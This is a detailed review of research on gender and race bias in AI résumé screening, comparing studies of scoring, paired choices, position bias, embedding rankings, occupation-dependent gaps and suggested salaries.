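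A yes-or-no answer can also hide changes in how the model rates a candidate. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. If losing three requirements doesn't change the decision, changing the name is unlikely to. A study that finds no gender gap in callbacks could therefore still miss a gap in scores, which would matter to an employer who ranks applicants by score.

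Gemini 2.5 Flash showed practically no gender gap in callbacks in one study, but in another, conducted in Japanese, it scored women clearly higher. The different questions put to the model may explain this, but the two studies also used different résumés and languages.

### Did the direction reverse between model generations?

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. Their data support this for the models they tested, but only one of those models was from the older generation, and other studies of models from 2023 suggest otherwise.

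Gaebler and colleagues found higher ratings for women in a panel of models that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. GPT-3.5 also favoured women in that study, and in those by An and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Only Armstrong and colleagues found that it slightly favoured men, and not for every question. Later models therefore can't have reversed a general bias towards men.

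The occupation might explain why GPT-3.5 favoured women in the teaching study. It doesn't explain the disagreement with An and colleagues, who also used entry-level jobs and found that women scored higher regardless of the share of women in the job. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the studies may not have used the same one.

The results may also differ because the studies asked the model different questions. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected so few applicants that the result depends entirely on who fell into the bottom tenth. An and colleagues measured the average score of all applicants. A model could score women higher on average and still reject slightly more of the weakest women. This is a guess, and checking it would require asking GPT-3.5 both questions about the same résumés.

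Gao and colleagues' setup was also quite far from real screening. They selected jobs with words such as "assistant", "associate" and "coordinator" in the title, so the results may not apply to senior positions. The model saw the employer, job title, location and date, but no description of the job or its requirements. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, although an employer might well leave it on. Vohra and Ravikiran found that reasoning shrank a racial gap, which suggests that it could affect a gender gap too.

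Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates, once they added realistic context to the prompt. That is twice the largest gender gap in the table, which suggests that the small gaps found with a bare prompt may underestimate how strongly some hiring systems favour women.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test by Gao and colleagues but 45% in their gender test, although they describe the prompt and settings as the same. Most other models advanced about the same share in both. This unexplained difference is far larger than the effect of any name on GPT-oss-120b's decisions, so there is little reason to trust its gender gap of 0.68 points.

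Among the later models, the average gap favouring women shrinks from 2.3 points for the four models from 2024 to 0.8 for the four from 2025 and 0.3 for the four from 2026. Without Claude 3 Haiku, the 2024 average falls to 1.1. The three groups also contain models of different sizes from different companies. OpenAI's models moved from favouring men, to favouring women, to no measurable gap. This would fit the theory that developers first overcorrected in post-training and then became more careful, but a handful of small models isn't enough to establish it.

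### Gender combined with race

A gender gap averaged over all applicants can be very different from the gap within each racial group. In the study by An and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 scored White women 0.22 points higher than White men, Black women 0.38 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. Women therefore scored 0.68 points higher than men among Black applicants, about three times the gap among White applicants. The overall gap of 0.45 points is the average of the two.

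The average racial gap is even more misleading. Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants overall, because Black women scored higher than White women while Black men scored lower than White men. An audit that tested race and gender separately would have found a bias in favour of women and almost no racial bias, and would have missed that Black men scored lowest.

An and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the applicants. Compared with similar White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired and White women 1.4 points more likely, while Black men would be 1.4 points less likely. Most of the other models also scored Black men lower than White men, according to VoxDev.

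Other studies don't show the same disadvantage for Black men. Gaebler and colleagues found that most of their models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, with smaller differences for the Mistral models. But they estimated the effects of race and gender separately, which could hide a penalty that applies only to Black men.

In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while the later models favoured Black applicants by up to 3.01 points or showed no significant gap. These racial gaps combine men and women, and the gender gaps combine Black and White applicants, so neither can show whether the newer models treat Black men worse than Black women or White men. The researchers did collect the data needed to find out.

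Gao and colleagues report that models favouring White applicants also tend to favour men, and they suggest that a common mechanism in post-training shifts both biases. But this pattern depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.31 across all 13 models and about −0.07, or practically zero, without that model. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap favouring women but no significant racial gap, and Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap favouring Black applicants but only a modest one favouring women. An employer therefore can't infer much about a model's gender bias from a test of its racial bias.

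The combined pattern can also depend on what the model is asked to produce. When Keita and colleagues asked for salary estimates instead of scores, the estimates were higher for men than for women in every racial group.

### What is known about the newest models

Researchers have usually tested models that were already a generation old, or smaller and cheaper versions, to keep tens of thousands of requests affordable. Of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias, several are small versions with "mini", "flash" or "Haiku" in their names. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest models. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because employers may also use small models to save money.

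Vohra and Ravikiran tested some newer and larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups in hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out a gap much above half a point. Their main estimates concern race. The absence of a racial gap is only weak evidence that the gender gap is small, because the two gaps are only loosely related in other models.

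Roy and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B on 210 résumés for jobs in India. They used men's and women's first names but mainly studied surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. They found no significant difference in average scores between those surnames and others, but the scores in single comparisons could be far apart. For one version of a surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek's model gave "Rahul Damor" 30 points out of 100 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. In other comparisons, the surname associated with a disadvantaged caste scored higher, so these gaps may be due to chance rather than caste bias, though they could still hurt individual applicants.

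The most recent models with published results on gender date from early 2026. They include GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1, tested on yes-or-no decisions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on scoring. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026, though their developers may have run their own tests. Results for older models are a poor guide to these newer ones, because gender gaps have differed so much even between models from the same company.

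## Tests in which the model compares or ranks candidates

Employers often want to know which applicant is best rather than how good each one is. When a language model chooses between a man and a woman with similar résumés, it tends to pick the woman, and the gap looks much larger than when the model scores each résumé separately. Rankings by embedding models are less consistent. The models in the best-known study favoured men far more often than women, but some other embedding models favour women.

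### Why a direct choice can reveal a small preference

Suppose a man and a woman have equally good CVs, but a model adds a tiny bonus for a woman's name, rating his CV 8.00 out of ten and hers 8.02. If the employer asks for whole-number scores, both candidates get 8 and the bonus doesn't show. If the employer asks which candidate is better, the woman wins every time the model compares those two CVs. If the man's CV were worth 8.40 instead, he would win despite the bonus.

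The gap in choices therefore depends on how closely matched the candidates are, as well as on the size of the bonus. Call the bonus *g*, and suppose that the woman's CV can be better or worse than the man's by any amount up to *D*, with all values equally likely. If *g* is smaller than *D*, the share of cases in which the model chooses the woman is

½ + *g* / (2*D*)

If the model adds 0.04 points to the woman's score and the CVs never differ by more than 0.29 points, it would choose the woman about 57% of the time and the man 43%. If the CVs differ by up to two points, the same bonus would lead it to choose the woman only 51% of the time. A 14-point gap in choices can therefore come from the same bias as a gap of a few hundredths of a point in scores. The same bias will produce a bigger gap in choices when a study uses very similar candidates.

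### Choosing between a man and a woman

The main evidence on direct choices comes from Rozado (2026), *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. He tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 70 professions. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each profession. For each job description, Rozado drew two CVs from the same profession, put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and asked the model to choose the more qualified candidate. The two CVs differed, unlike those in a standard paired-résumé test, but he then swapped the names and asked again, so each CV appeared once as a man's and once as a woman's.

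The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 valid answers. Each of the 22 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. As a group, the models also significantly favoured women in every profession except carpentry, where they chose women more often but the difference was not significant. Larger models and models that reason before answering were no less biased than the others.

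If a model chooses the same CV after the names are swapped, the man and the woman are each chosen once. The gap of 13.8 percentage points must therefore come from pairs in which the model chose the same name both times. In at least 13.8% of pairs, it chose the woman both times.

Rozado also varied the gender cue. Adding a line stating the candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. Putting pronouns after one candidate's name slightly helped that candidate, whether a man or a woman, and candidates with pronouns won 53.0% of the time.

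When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. Because the labels didn't indicate gender, this reflected a slight preference for the label A rather than for men. The gap between men and women disappeared when he alternated the labels between them.

Rozado also had the models rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. CVs with women's names averaged 8.65 and those with men's names 8.61 (Rozado, 2025, preprint), and no single model showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. A 0.04-point bonus for women could explain their 56.9% selection rate in the paired test, but only if the paired CVs were nearly equal in quality. They may well have been, since language models wrote them all from similar instructions. Alternatively, comparing a man and a woman directly may make gender affect the answer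 more. Ratings on a finer scale, such as 0 to 1,000, would help show which explanation is right.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that gender works mainly as a tie-breaker. They built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other, and pairs in which the candidates were equally qualified. The nine models they tested could choose either candidate or neither. When one candidate was better, the models overrated the weaker one about equally often regardless of that candidate's race and gender. When the candidates were equal and their awards or memberships revealed race and gender, the models wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

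Some models were much better than others at recognising a tie. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose between equal candidates 99% of the time and GPT-5 98%, but Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. When Castleman and colleagues required a choice, most models leaned towards women, while GPT-5 was close to even.

A model that is allowed to declare a tie may do so even when one candidate is better. When the résumés differed by a single qualification, GPT-5 chose the better candidate in 83% to 90% of cases, depending on which model had written the résumés. For most of the nine models, the great majority of failures to choose the better candidate were ties rather than choices of the weaker one.

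### Promotions and layoffs

Rozado wrote a follow-up, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. He gave 20 models a choice between a man and a woman in 24 situations, again swapping the genders. Being chosen was good for the person in half of the situations, such as a promotion, a board seat or a mortgage, and bad in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction. None of the situations involved screening résumés, but several were decisions employers make.

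For the good outcomes, the models chose women 56.4% of the time when the documents stated gender, and 54.1% when only the names revealed it. The preference was significant in ten of the twelve situations, and the two exceptions were both medical. For the bad outcomes, the models chose men only 51.3% of the time. The only bad outcome with a significant gap was a relationship dispute, in which the models more often blamed the man.

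This is some evidence against the idea that a woman's name simply adds a small bonus, because a model would then choose the man for a layoff about as often as it chooses the woman for a promotion. One possible explanation is that the documents for bad outcomes differed more clearly in content, so fewer decisions were close. The models' preference for the first-listed person was also much weaker or absent in these situations, which is consistent with this explanation. Another possibility is that models handle decisions that harm someone more carefully. Asking about both promotion and layoff for the same pair of employees would help separate the two explanations.

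### Position bias

The order in which candidates were listed mattered more than their gender in Rozado's main experiment. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 chose the first significantly more often than the second. The exception, a Gemini reasoning model, chose the second more often. In the follow-up, when being chosen was a good outcome, the models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time.

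The woman was listed first in half the requests, so position bias can't explain why women won more often. It probably makes the preference for women look smaller than it is. If position alone decided 27% of the choices and had no effect on the rest, the first-listed candidate would win 63.5% of the time, which is the rate Rozado found. Women would win half of the choices decided by position, so they would need to win about 59% of the others to reach 56.9% overall.

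The direction of position bias can change with the quality of the candidates. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on résumés for four professions, sorted into four levels of quality. All three models tended to choose the first candidate when the résumés were the best and the second when they were weaker, although Llama 3 8B switched at a lower level of quality than the others. With three candidates, GPT-4o-mini favoured the middle one at three of the four levels.

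Yin and colleagues also compared the effects of position and gender. GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time at a temperature of zero, but it chose the candidate in the favoured position in 92.8% of mixed-gender pairs, almost the same as the 93.6% for same-gender pairs. Gender had more influence on Llama 3 8B, which chose the candidate in the favoured position in 89.2% of same-gender pairs but 72.3% of mixed-gender pairs. When a candidate won from the worse position, the winner was nearly always a woman. These rates overstate how often position decides between ordinary applicants, because the researchers picked résumés whose ranking depended on the order.

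Position bias can do more than decide between equally rated candidates. It can also hide a model's preference for one of them. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model values candidate *a* at 5.0 and candidate *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whoever comes first. At a temperature of zero, the first candidate always wins, so asking in both orders gives one win each and looks like a tie, even though the model rates *b* higher. To simulate a higher temperature, the example then adds a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first candidate's value. Candidate *b* now wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, or 62.5% overall, which reveals the preference.

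A model with a strong position bias can also appear perfectly neutral between men and women at a temperature of zero, even if it leans towards one of them. Researchers who test direct choices should therefore swap the order of the candidates and also repeat each request at a higher temperature.

An employer can stop position bias from favouring one gender on average by showing the model the candidates in random order, but some decisions will then depend on chance. A fixed order can be worse. If the software lists applicants by length of unbroken employment, for example, more men may appear near the top, and position bias would then create a gender gap that no name-swapping test would detect.

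Yin and colleagues also found preferences between individual names. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, though both are common White American men's names. A study with only a few names could easily mistake such a preference for gender bias. Rozado used 110 men's and 110 women's names, which makes that mistake unlikely.

### How an embedding model ranks applicants

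Software that uses an embedding model scores each résumé by its similarity to the job description, without comparing candidates with each other. The software usually adds a short instruction to the job description, such as to find suitable résumés. The top few résumés, or the top few per cent, then go to a recruiter or another model.

A small effect can change the decision for applicants near the cut-off. Suppose 500 people apply, the top 50 go through, and the résumé in 50th place has a similarity of 0.712. If ten others lie between 0.710 and 0.712, a name that lowers the similarity by 0.002 can move that applicant down ten places and take away the chance of an interview. An applicant in fifth place would probably still go through with the same reduction.

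Résumés tend to receive similarity scores that are close together. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports that résumés from the same occupation as the job scored only 0.044 higher on average than résumés from other occupations. Scores probably differ even less among suitable applicants.

Gender could easily affect these numbers. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) examined nine embedding models using short biographies and found that all of them encoded substantial information about gender. That information alone doesn't determine whether a ranking favours men or women.

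### The study behind the 11% figure

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models that were among the best open models in early 2024: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They used 554 publicly available résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers, designers and secondary school teachers. They put a name with the surname Williams at the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. For each job description, they took the 10% of résumés most similar to it and checked whether men's and women's names appeared equally often.

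Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests. Men's names were significantly favoured in 14 of them (51.9%) and women's names in three (11.1%), all from GritLM. The other ten (37%) showed no significant difference.

The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports that the models favoured "female-associated names only 11% of the time". This is the share of tests in which women did significantly better than men, though it is often misunderstood as the share of places women got. A test counts as favouring men even if they got only slightly more than half the places, as long as the difference was statistically significant. The ten tests without a significant difference do not prove that the models treated men and women equally, although Wilson and Caliskan's own summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025),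 describes them as equal selection rates.

The overall preference for men looks less secure when each racial group is considered separately. Among White names, women were ahead in seven tests and men in five, with no significant difference in 15. Among Black names, women were ahead in 18 tests and men in four. Men can still be ahead overall because each comparison takes the top 10% of a different pool, and which gender is ahead can depend on where the cut-off falls. An employer who used a different cut-off might see a different gender gap.

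Résumé length also mattered. When Wilson and Caliskan reduced each résumé to a name and a job title, the number of tests with a significant gender gap rose from 17 to 23, entirely because of results favouring women.

The choice of names had an even larger effect on the racial results. The models preferred White names in most tests when those names were about five times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, which is roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. When the researchers used White names about as common as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 14 tests and White names in six. The men's and women's names within each race were similarly common, so frequency is a less likely explanation for the gender gap. But the most common White women's names, May and Hope, are also ordinary words, and a model may not treat them mainly as names.

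### Rankings that move for other reasons

A résumé can also drop in a ranking after a change that has nothing to do with gender. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral on 154 job advertisements. They took the top 5, 10 or 100 résumés for each job, made a change, and counted how many fell out of that group.

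Changing a man's name to a woman's, or the reverse, removed about 32% of the résumés from the top five on average. The figure was about 25% for résumés from a public collection, which were more varied than those the researchers generated. But replacing a name with another of the same gender and race had a very similar effect. Typing errors in ten characters and changes to the spacing also removed many résumés, though usually fewer than name changes did. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73%.

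A résumé that falls in the ranking after a change of gender isn't, by itself, evidence of gender bias. Researchers need to compare the effect with that of switching to another name of the same gender, and to check whether changes in one direction lower rankings more than changes in the other. Seshadri and colleagues found such differences between directions. With Mistral's model, 63% of the résumés in the top five dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, compared with 28% when a woman's became a man's, a large gap that favours men. The other three models showed the opposite pattern, which favours women.

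The same instability appears in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a test by staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. They added cues about sex, age, disability and other traits to 100 fictitious candidates for five jobs. Changes in similarity and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits they had set. Two other measures, how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking put qualified people at the top, gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral version with no added cue. With only five jobs, the test demonstrates a method more than it provides strong evidence that such rankings are fair.

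An embedding model can pick up gender from word forms as well as names. In French, a developer's profile usually has to use either the masculine *développeur* or the feminine *développeuse*, so removing the name doesn't hide the applicant's gender. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested newer embedding models on 669 pairs of freelancer profiles in five languages. The profiles in each pair differed only in gendered wording. They found disparities in languages with grammatical gender. Models of similar size differed markedly, and larger models weren't systematically fairer. Most of the other research on embedding models uses English résumés, where this problem barely arises.

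### Why the two designs disagree

Rozado's study and Wilson and Caliskan's are often cited as evidence for opposite conclusions, but they differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Rozado | Wilson and Caliskan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 models that write answers | Three embedding models |
| Task | Choose the better of two candidates | Keep the 10% of résumés most similar to the job description |
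| Résumés | Written by language models | From a public collection |
| Names | 110 men's and 110 women's, with random surnames | 40 men's and 40 women's, all with the surname Williams |
| Measure | Share of choices | Share of tests with a significant gap |
| Result | Women chosen 56.9% of the time | Men ahead in 14 tests, women in three, neither in ten |

The measure makes the contrast look larger than it is. If Rozado had counted tests in the same way, women would have been ahead for all 22 models, though they won only 57% of the choices. But counting differently wouldn't reverse either result.

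The type of model is a more plausible explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training may have pushed models that write answers towards favouring women. Embedding models are mostly trained to place matching texts close together and others far apart, so developers have less occasion to correct associations between gender and work. The tasks also differ, because Rozado's models had to judge who was more qualified, while the embedding models measured similarity to a job description, which is only a rough substitute for being good at the job.

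But Seshadri and colleagues found that only one of the embedding models they tested favoured men. That model came from Mistral, and all three of Wilson and Caliskan's models were built on Mistral-7B, an earlier model from the same company. Wilson and Caliskan's result may therefore reflect one family of models rather than embedding models in general. This explanation is tentative, because GritLM belongs to the same family and produced every result that favoured women.

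GritLM could help show whether the task affects which gender a model favours, because its developers trained it both to produce embeddings and to write answers. Researchers could have it rank résumés by similarity and then compare the same résumés, with the same names, in pairs. If it favoured men in the ranking and women in the paired comparisons, the task would explain the difference.

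## How the direction of bias changes with the occupation

A model can favour men for some jobs and women for others, so an average over all jobs may show almost no gap. The most detailed evidence for this in recent models comes from *Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS on 16 November 2026. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan had six language models write résumés for men and women in 98 occupations, evaluate the applicants and suggest salaries. Women scored lower than men in occupations with very few women, and higher in occupations where most workers are women.

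### How the models wrote the résumés

The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. Several are larger than the "mini" and "flash" versions used in many other tests. The models generated 35,280 résumés for jobs in the US labour market, an average of 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The researchers assigned gender at random in the prompts (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026).

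Because the assignment was random and the models generated the careers, any systematic difference between the men's and women's résumés came from the models. In real applications, men's and women's résumés differ partly because their careers do.

The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely help anyone get promoted. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess from the remaining text whether a model had written each résumé for a man or a woman. The program was right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two equally large groups.

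Removing the name from a model-written résumé therefore may not hide the applicant's gender from screening software. But the 81% figure doesn't measure how much harm the wording does, because the program could have relied on words that make no difference to a recruiter. The figure also applies only to these generated résumés. Real applicants edit what a model writes for them, and many write their own.

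The differences in content shrank when the researchers gave the models detailed information about the applicant's education and experience, probably because the models then had less to invent. An applicant who types in only a job title and a gender is likely to get a more stereotyped résumé than one who supplies those details.

### How the models scored the applicants

In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, women scored higher by about the same percentage. Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

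The researchers also simulated the first round of selection. In occupations with less than 10% women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to get through. A gap in scores can become a larger gap in selection because many applicants score near the cut-off. If the average score is 80 out of 100, for example, a 2.7% gap is about 2.2 points. If about 2.2% of applicants are in each one-point band just above the cut-off, lowering everyone's score by 2.2 points puts about 4.8% of applicants below it.

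Such a gap is more serious when the employer advances fewer people. If 50% of the men advance, 45.2% of the women do, and the impact ratio is 0.90. If only 20% of the men advance, the same gap means that 15.2% of the women do, and the impact ratio falls to 0.76, below the level that US regulators treat as a warning sign.

The researchers separated the effect of the applicant's stated gender on the score gap from the effect of the wording the model chose when it wrote the résumé. Suppose a model gives 80 points to a résumé it wrote for a man, 79 to the same text when the researchers relabel the applicant as a woman, and 77.8 to the résumé it wrote for a woman. The label accounts for 1 point of the 2.2-point gap, and the wording accounts for the other 1.2.

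According to Antipov, both the label and the wording affected the scores. A standard paired-résumé test changes only the label, so it misses the effect of the wording and may underestimate the disadvantage for women who use a model to apply for jobs in male-dominated occupations.

Fuller career details reduced the differences in wording but didn't remove the bias in evaluation. Wang and colleagues similarly found that longer résumés mostly didn't shrink the gap in their scoring test. That gap favoured women, so whether a gap persists doesn't depend on which gender it favours.

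### How much the Bocconi results can support

Elass (2024) registered the plan for the project, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, in May 2024, well before most of the models existed. Registering a study in advance makes it harder to choose whichever outcome looks most striking afterwards. The public part of the plan lists two main outcomes, gender differences in the generated CVs and in screening rates. It mentions various occupations but doesn't predict that the direction of the gap would change between them. The registration therefore protects the overall comparison against this more than it protects the occupational pattern, although the full analysis plan, which is not public, may have covered the pattern.

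Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented earlier results under the same title in December 2024. They reported that the models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, and that this bias increased when models both wrote and screened the applications. In the 2026 version, which used mostly newer models, the average gap in scores had almost disappeared, but women were still at a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations. The researchers may have changed more than the models between the two versions, so this is only weak evidence that newer models are less biased against women overall.

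In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, describes AI as a mirror of the labour market. AI seems to reflect who holds the jobs better than how employers now choose between applicants. Like the employers in the field experiments that Schaerer and colleagues pooled, the Bocconi models favoured women in female-dominated occupations. But the models also favoured men in male-dominated ones, which those employers had stopped doing by about 2009.

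### Salaries and instructions

The gender differences in suggested salary didn't cancel out across occupations. When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested on average 1.6% less for women than for comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach 3.7%, or about $186 a month, in occupations where men's and women's actual pay is especially unequal. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far smaller than the real pay gap. But an applicant may take a model's suggestion as objective and ask for less in the interview.

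A model can therefore give men and women the same average scores and still suggest lower pay for women, so an employer who tests only the scores would miss the pay gap.

The way the researchers indicated gender also affected the results. When they used men's and women's names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the opposite. American applicants rarely state their gender on a résumé, so the results with names are probably closer to what an employer would see.

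The researchers also tried to correct the bias with instructions, but asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. According to Carrasco Farré, asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times women's 2.7% disadvantage in the most male-dominated occupations. The increase appeared regardless of occupation, including where women already had an advantage.

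Even a much milder instruction of this kind wouldn't work, because the direction of the bias depends on the occupation. A 2.7% bonus for women would remove their disadvantage in male-dominated occupations but double their advantage in female-dominated ones, so the correction has to vary by occupation.

### How opposite gaps cancel in an average

An audit can miss two large gaps, as in this invented example. An employer uses a model to screen 500 men and 500 women, all equally qualified, for each of two jobs.

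| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Gender gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 300 of 500 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 10, favouring men |
| Nurse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 10, favouring women |
| Both jobs | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0 |

The overall impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, but the ratio for each job separately is 0.83. Women who applied to be electricians do not benefit from the advantage other women had in nursing.

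The average also depends on the mix of jobs. If *q* is the share of applications that are for electrician jobs, with equal numbers of men and women applying for each job, the overall gap in percentage points is

gap = 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

where a positive number favours men. With three electrician applications for every nursing application, *q* is 0.75 and the gap is 5 points favouring men. With the proportions reversed, it is 5 points favouring women. Two researchers could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions just by choosing different jobs.

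The near-zero average in the Bocconi study also depends on the mix of jobs. If the 98 occupations contributed equal numbers of résumés, an occupation with few workers counted as much as one with millions. Weighting the occupations by their number of workers or vacancies could produce a gap in either direction.

Carrasco Farré concludes that an AI may look fair on average but not be fair in any particular occupation. This is possible, but the reported gaps of about 2.7% come from occupations with very few or very many women. If the gap changes steadily with the share of women, it would be close to zero in occupations with about as many women as men.

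He recommends auditing each occupation separately, which takes a lot of data. Suppose about half the applicants advance and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between men and women at the usual 5% significance threshold. With unrelated résumés for men and women, the auditor needs about 1,570 of each for every occupation. With paired résumés, about 310 pairs are enough if the model decides differently for the man and the woman in 10% of pairs. The auditor would also have to correct for testing so many occupations.

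### Matching men and women to job advertisements

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi studied the role of occupation using far more jobs but almost no information about the applicants. They took 332,044 real advertisements from India's National Career Services portal and asked six mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for a callback. According to the technology site eWeek, they ran more than 40 million simulations, or about 20 for each combination of model and advertisement.

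The share of callbacks that went to women ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across the models. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Llama-3.1 declined to choose in about 6% of cases.

These figures look much more extreme than those from tests with résumés, but the bias isn't necessarily much stronger. The prompt described the two candidates as equally qualified, so even a very weak preference could decide nearly every choice.

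Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi assigned each advertisement to an occupation in the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's system for grouping jobs. The models recommended women less often for male-dominated jobs and more often for jobs associated with women. The Bocconi study found the same pattern in a different country and with different models.

A model that almost always picks the man can still favor him more strongly for some jobs than for others. For example, it might give the woman a 2% chance of a callback for a warehouse job and a 9% chance for a receptionist job. It would recommend the man for both, so its recommendations would not show the difference. If researchers lowered the cut-off for recommending the woman to 5%, the model would recommend her for the receptionist job only. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore adjusted each model's cut-off until it recommended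 women for half of the jobs, which removed its overall preference for one gender and left the differences between jobs.

Even after the adjustment, most models recommended women for lower-paid jobs than they recommended men for. The exception was Llama-3, for which The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring* (2025) quotes a difference of about 15 log points in women's favour. The difference in log points is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between two wages, so the jobs recommended to women paid about 16% more than those recommended to men (*e*^0.15 ≈ 1.16).

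The Bocconi researchers compared the salaries that models suggested for men and women in the same occupation, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured which jobs each gender would get. The resulting gaps are different because a model could suggest identical salaries for men and women in every job and still lower women's earnings by recommending them for badly paid work.

### The wording of job advertisements

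Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also analysed the language of the advertisements and found that the models' recommendations closely followed traditional gender stereotypes. An employer may therefore influence who gets recommended by how it words the advertisement, even if the applicants and the job stay the same.

In real advertisements, wording and occupation usually change together. Advertisements for construction jobs mention physical strength, and those for childcare jobs mention patience. If a model recommends men when the advertisement mentions strength, it may be responding to the word or to an association between building work and men. To tell which, a researcher could describe one sales job in two ways, once as winning clients in a competitive market and once as building lasting relationships with them. If the duties, pay and requirements were identical, a difference in the recommendations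 would come from the wording.

An advertisement's wording can also affect the application, because applicants often paste the advertisement into a chatbot and ask for a matching cover letter. In *Probing Social Bias in Labor Market Text Generation by ChatGPT*, Ding, Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT write applications in response to real job advertisements and checked those applications for social bias. If stereotyped wording carries over from the advertisement, the screening model's input contains it twice, once in each document. The Bocconi results suggest that this could matter, since the wording of a résumé affected its score even apart from the applicant's stated gender.

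### Does cancellation explain the conflicting findings?

Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted one another because gender gaps run in opposite directions in different occupations, and some evidence fits this. Gaebler and colleagues tested applications for teaching jobs, where most applicants were women, and found that models favoured women. Guey and colleagues found almost no net gap in yes-or-no decisions, although individual questions showed large effects in both directions, as would happen if opposite gaps cancelled out.

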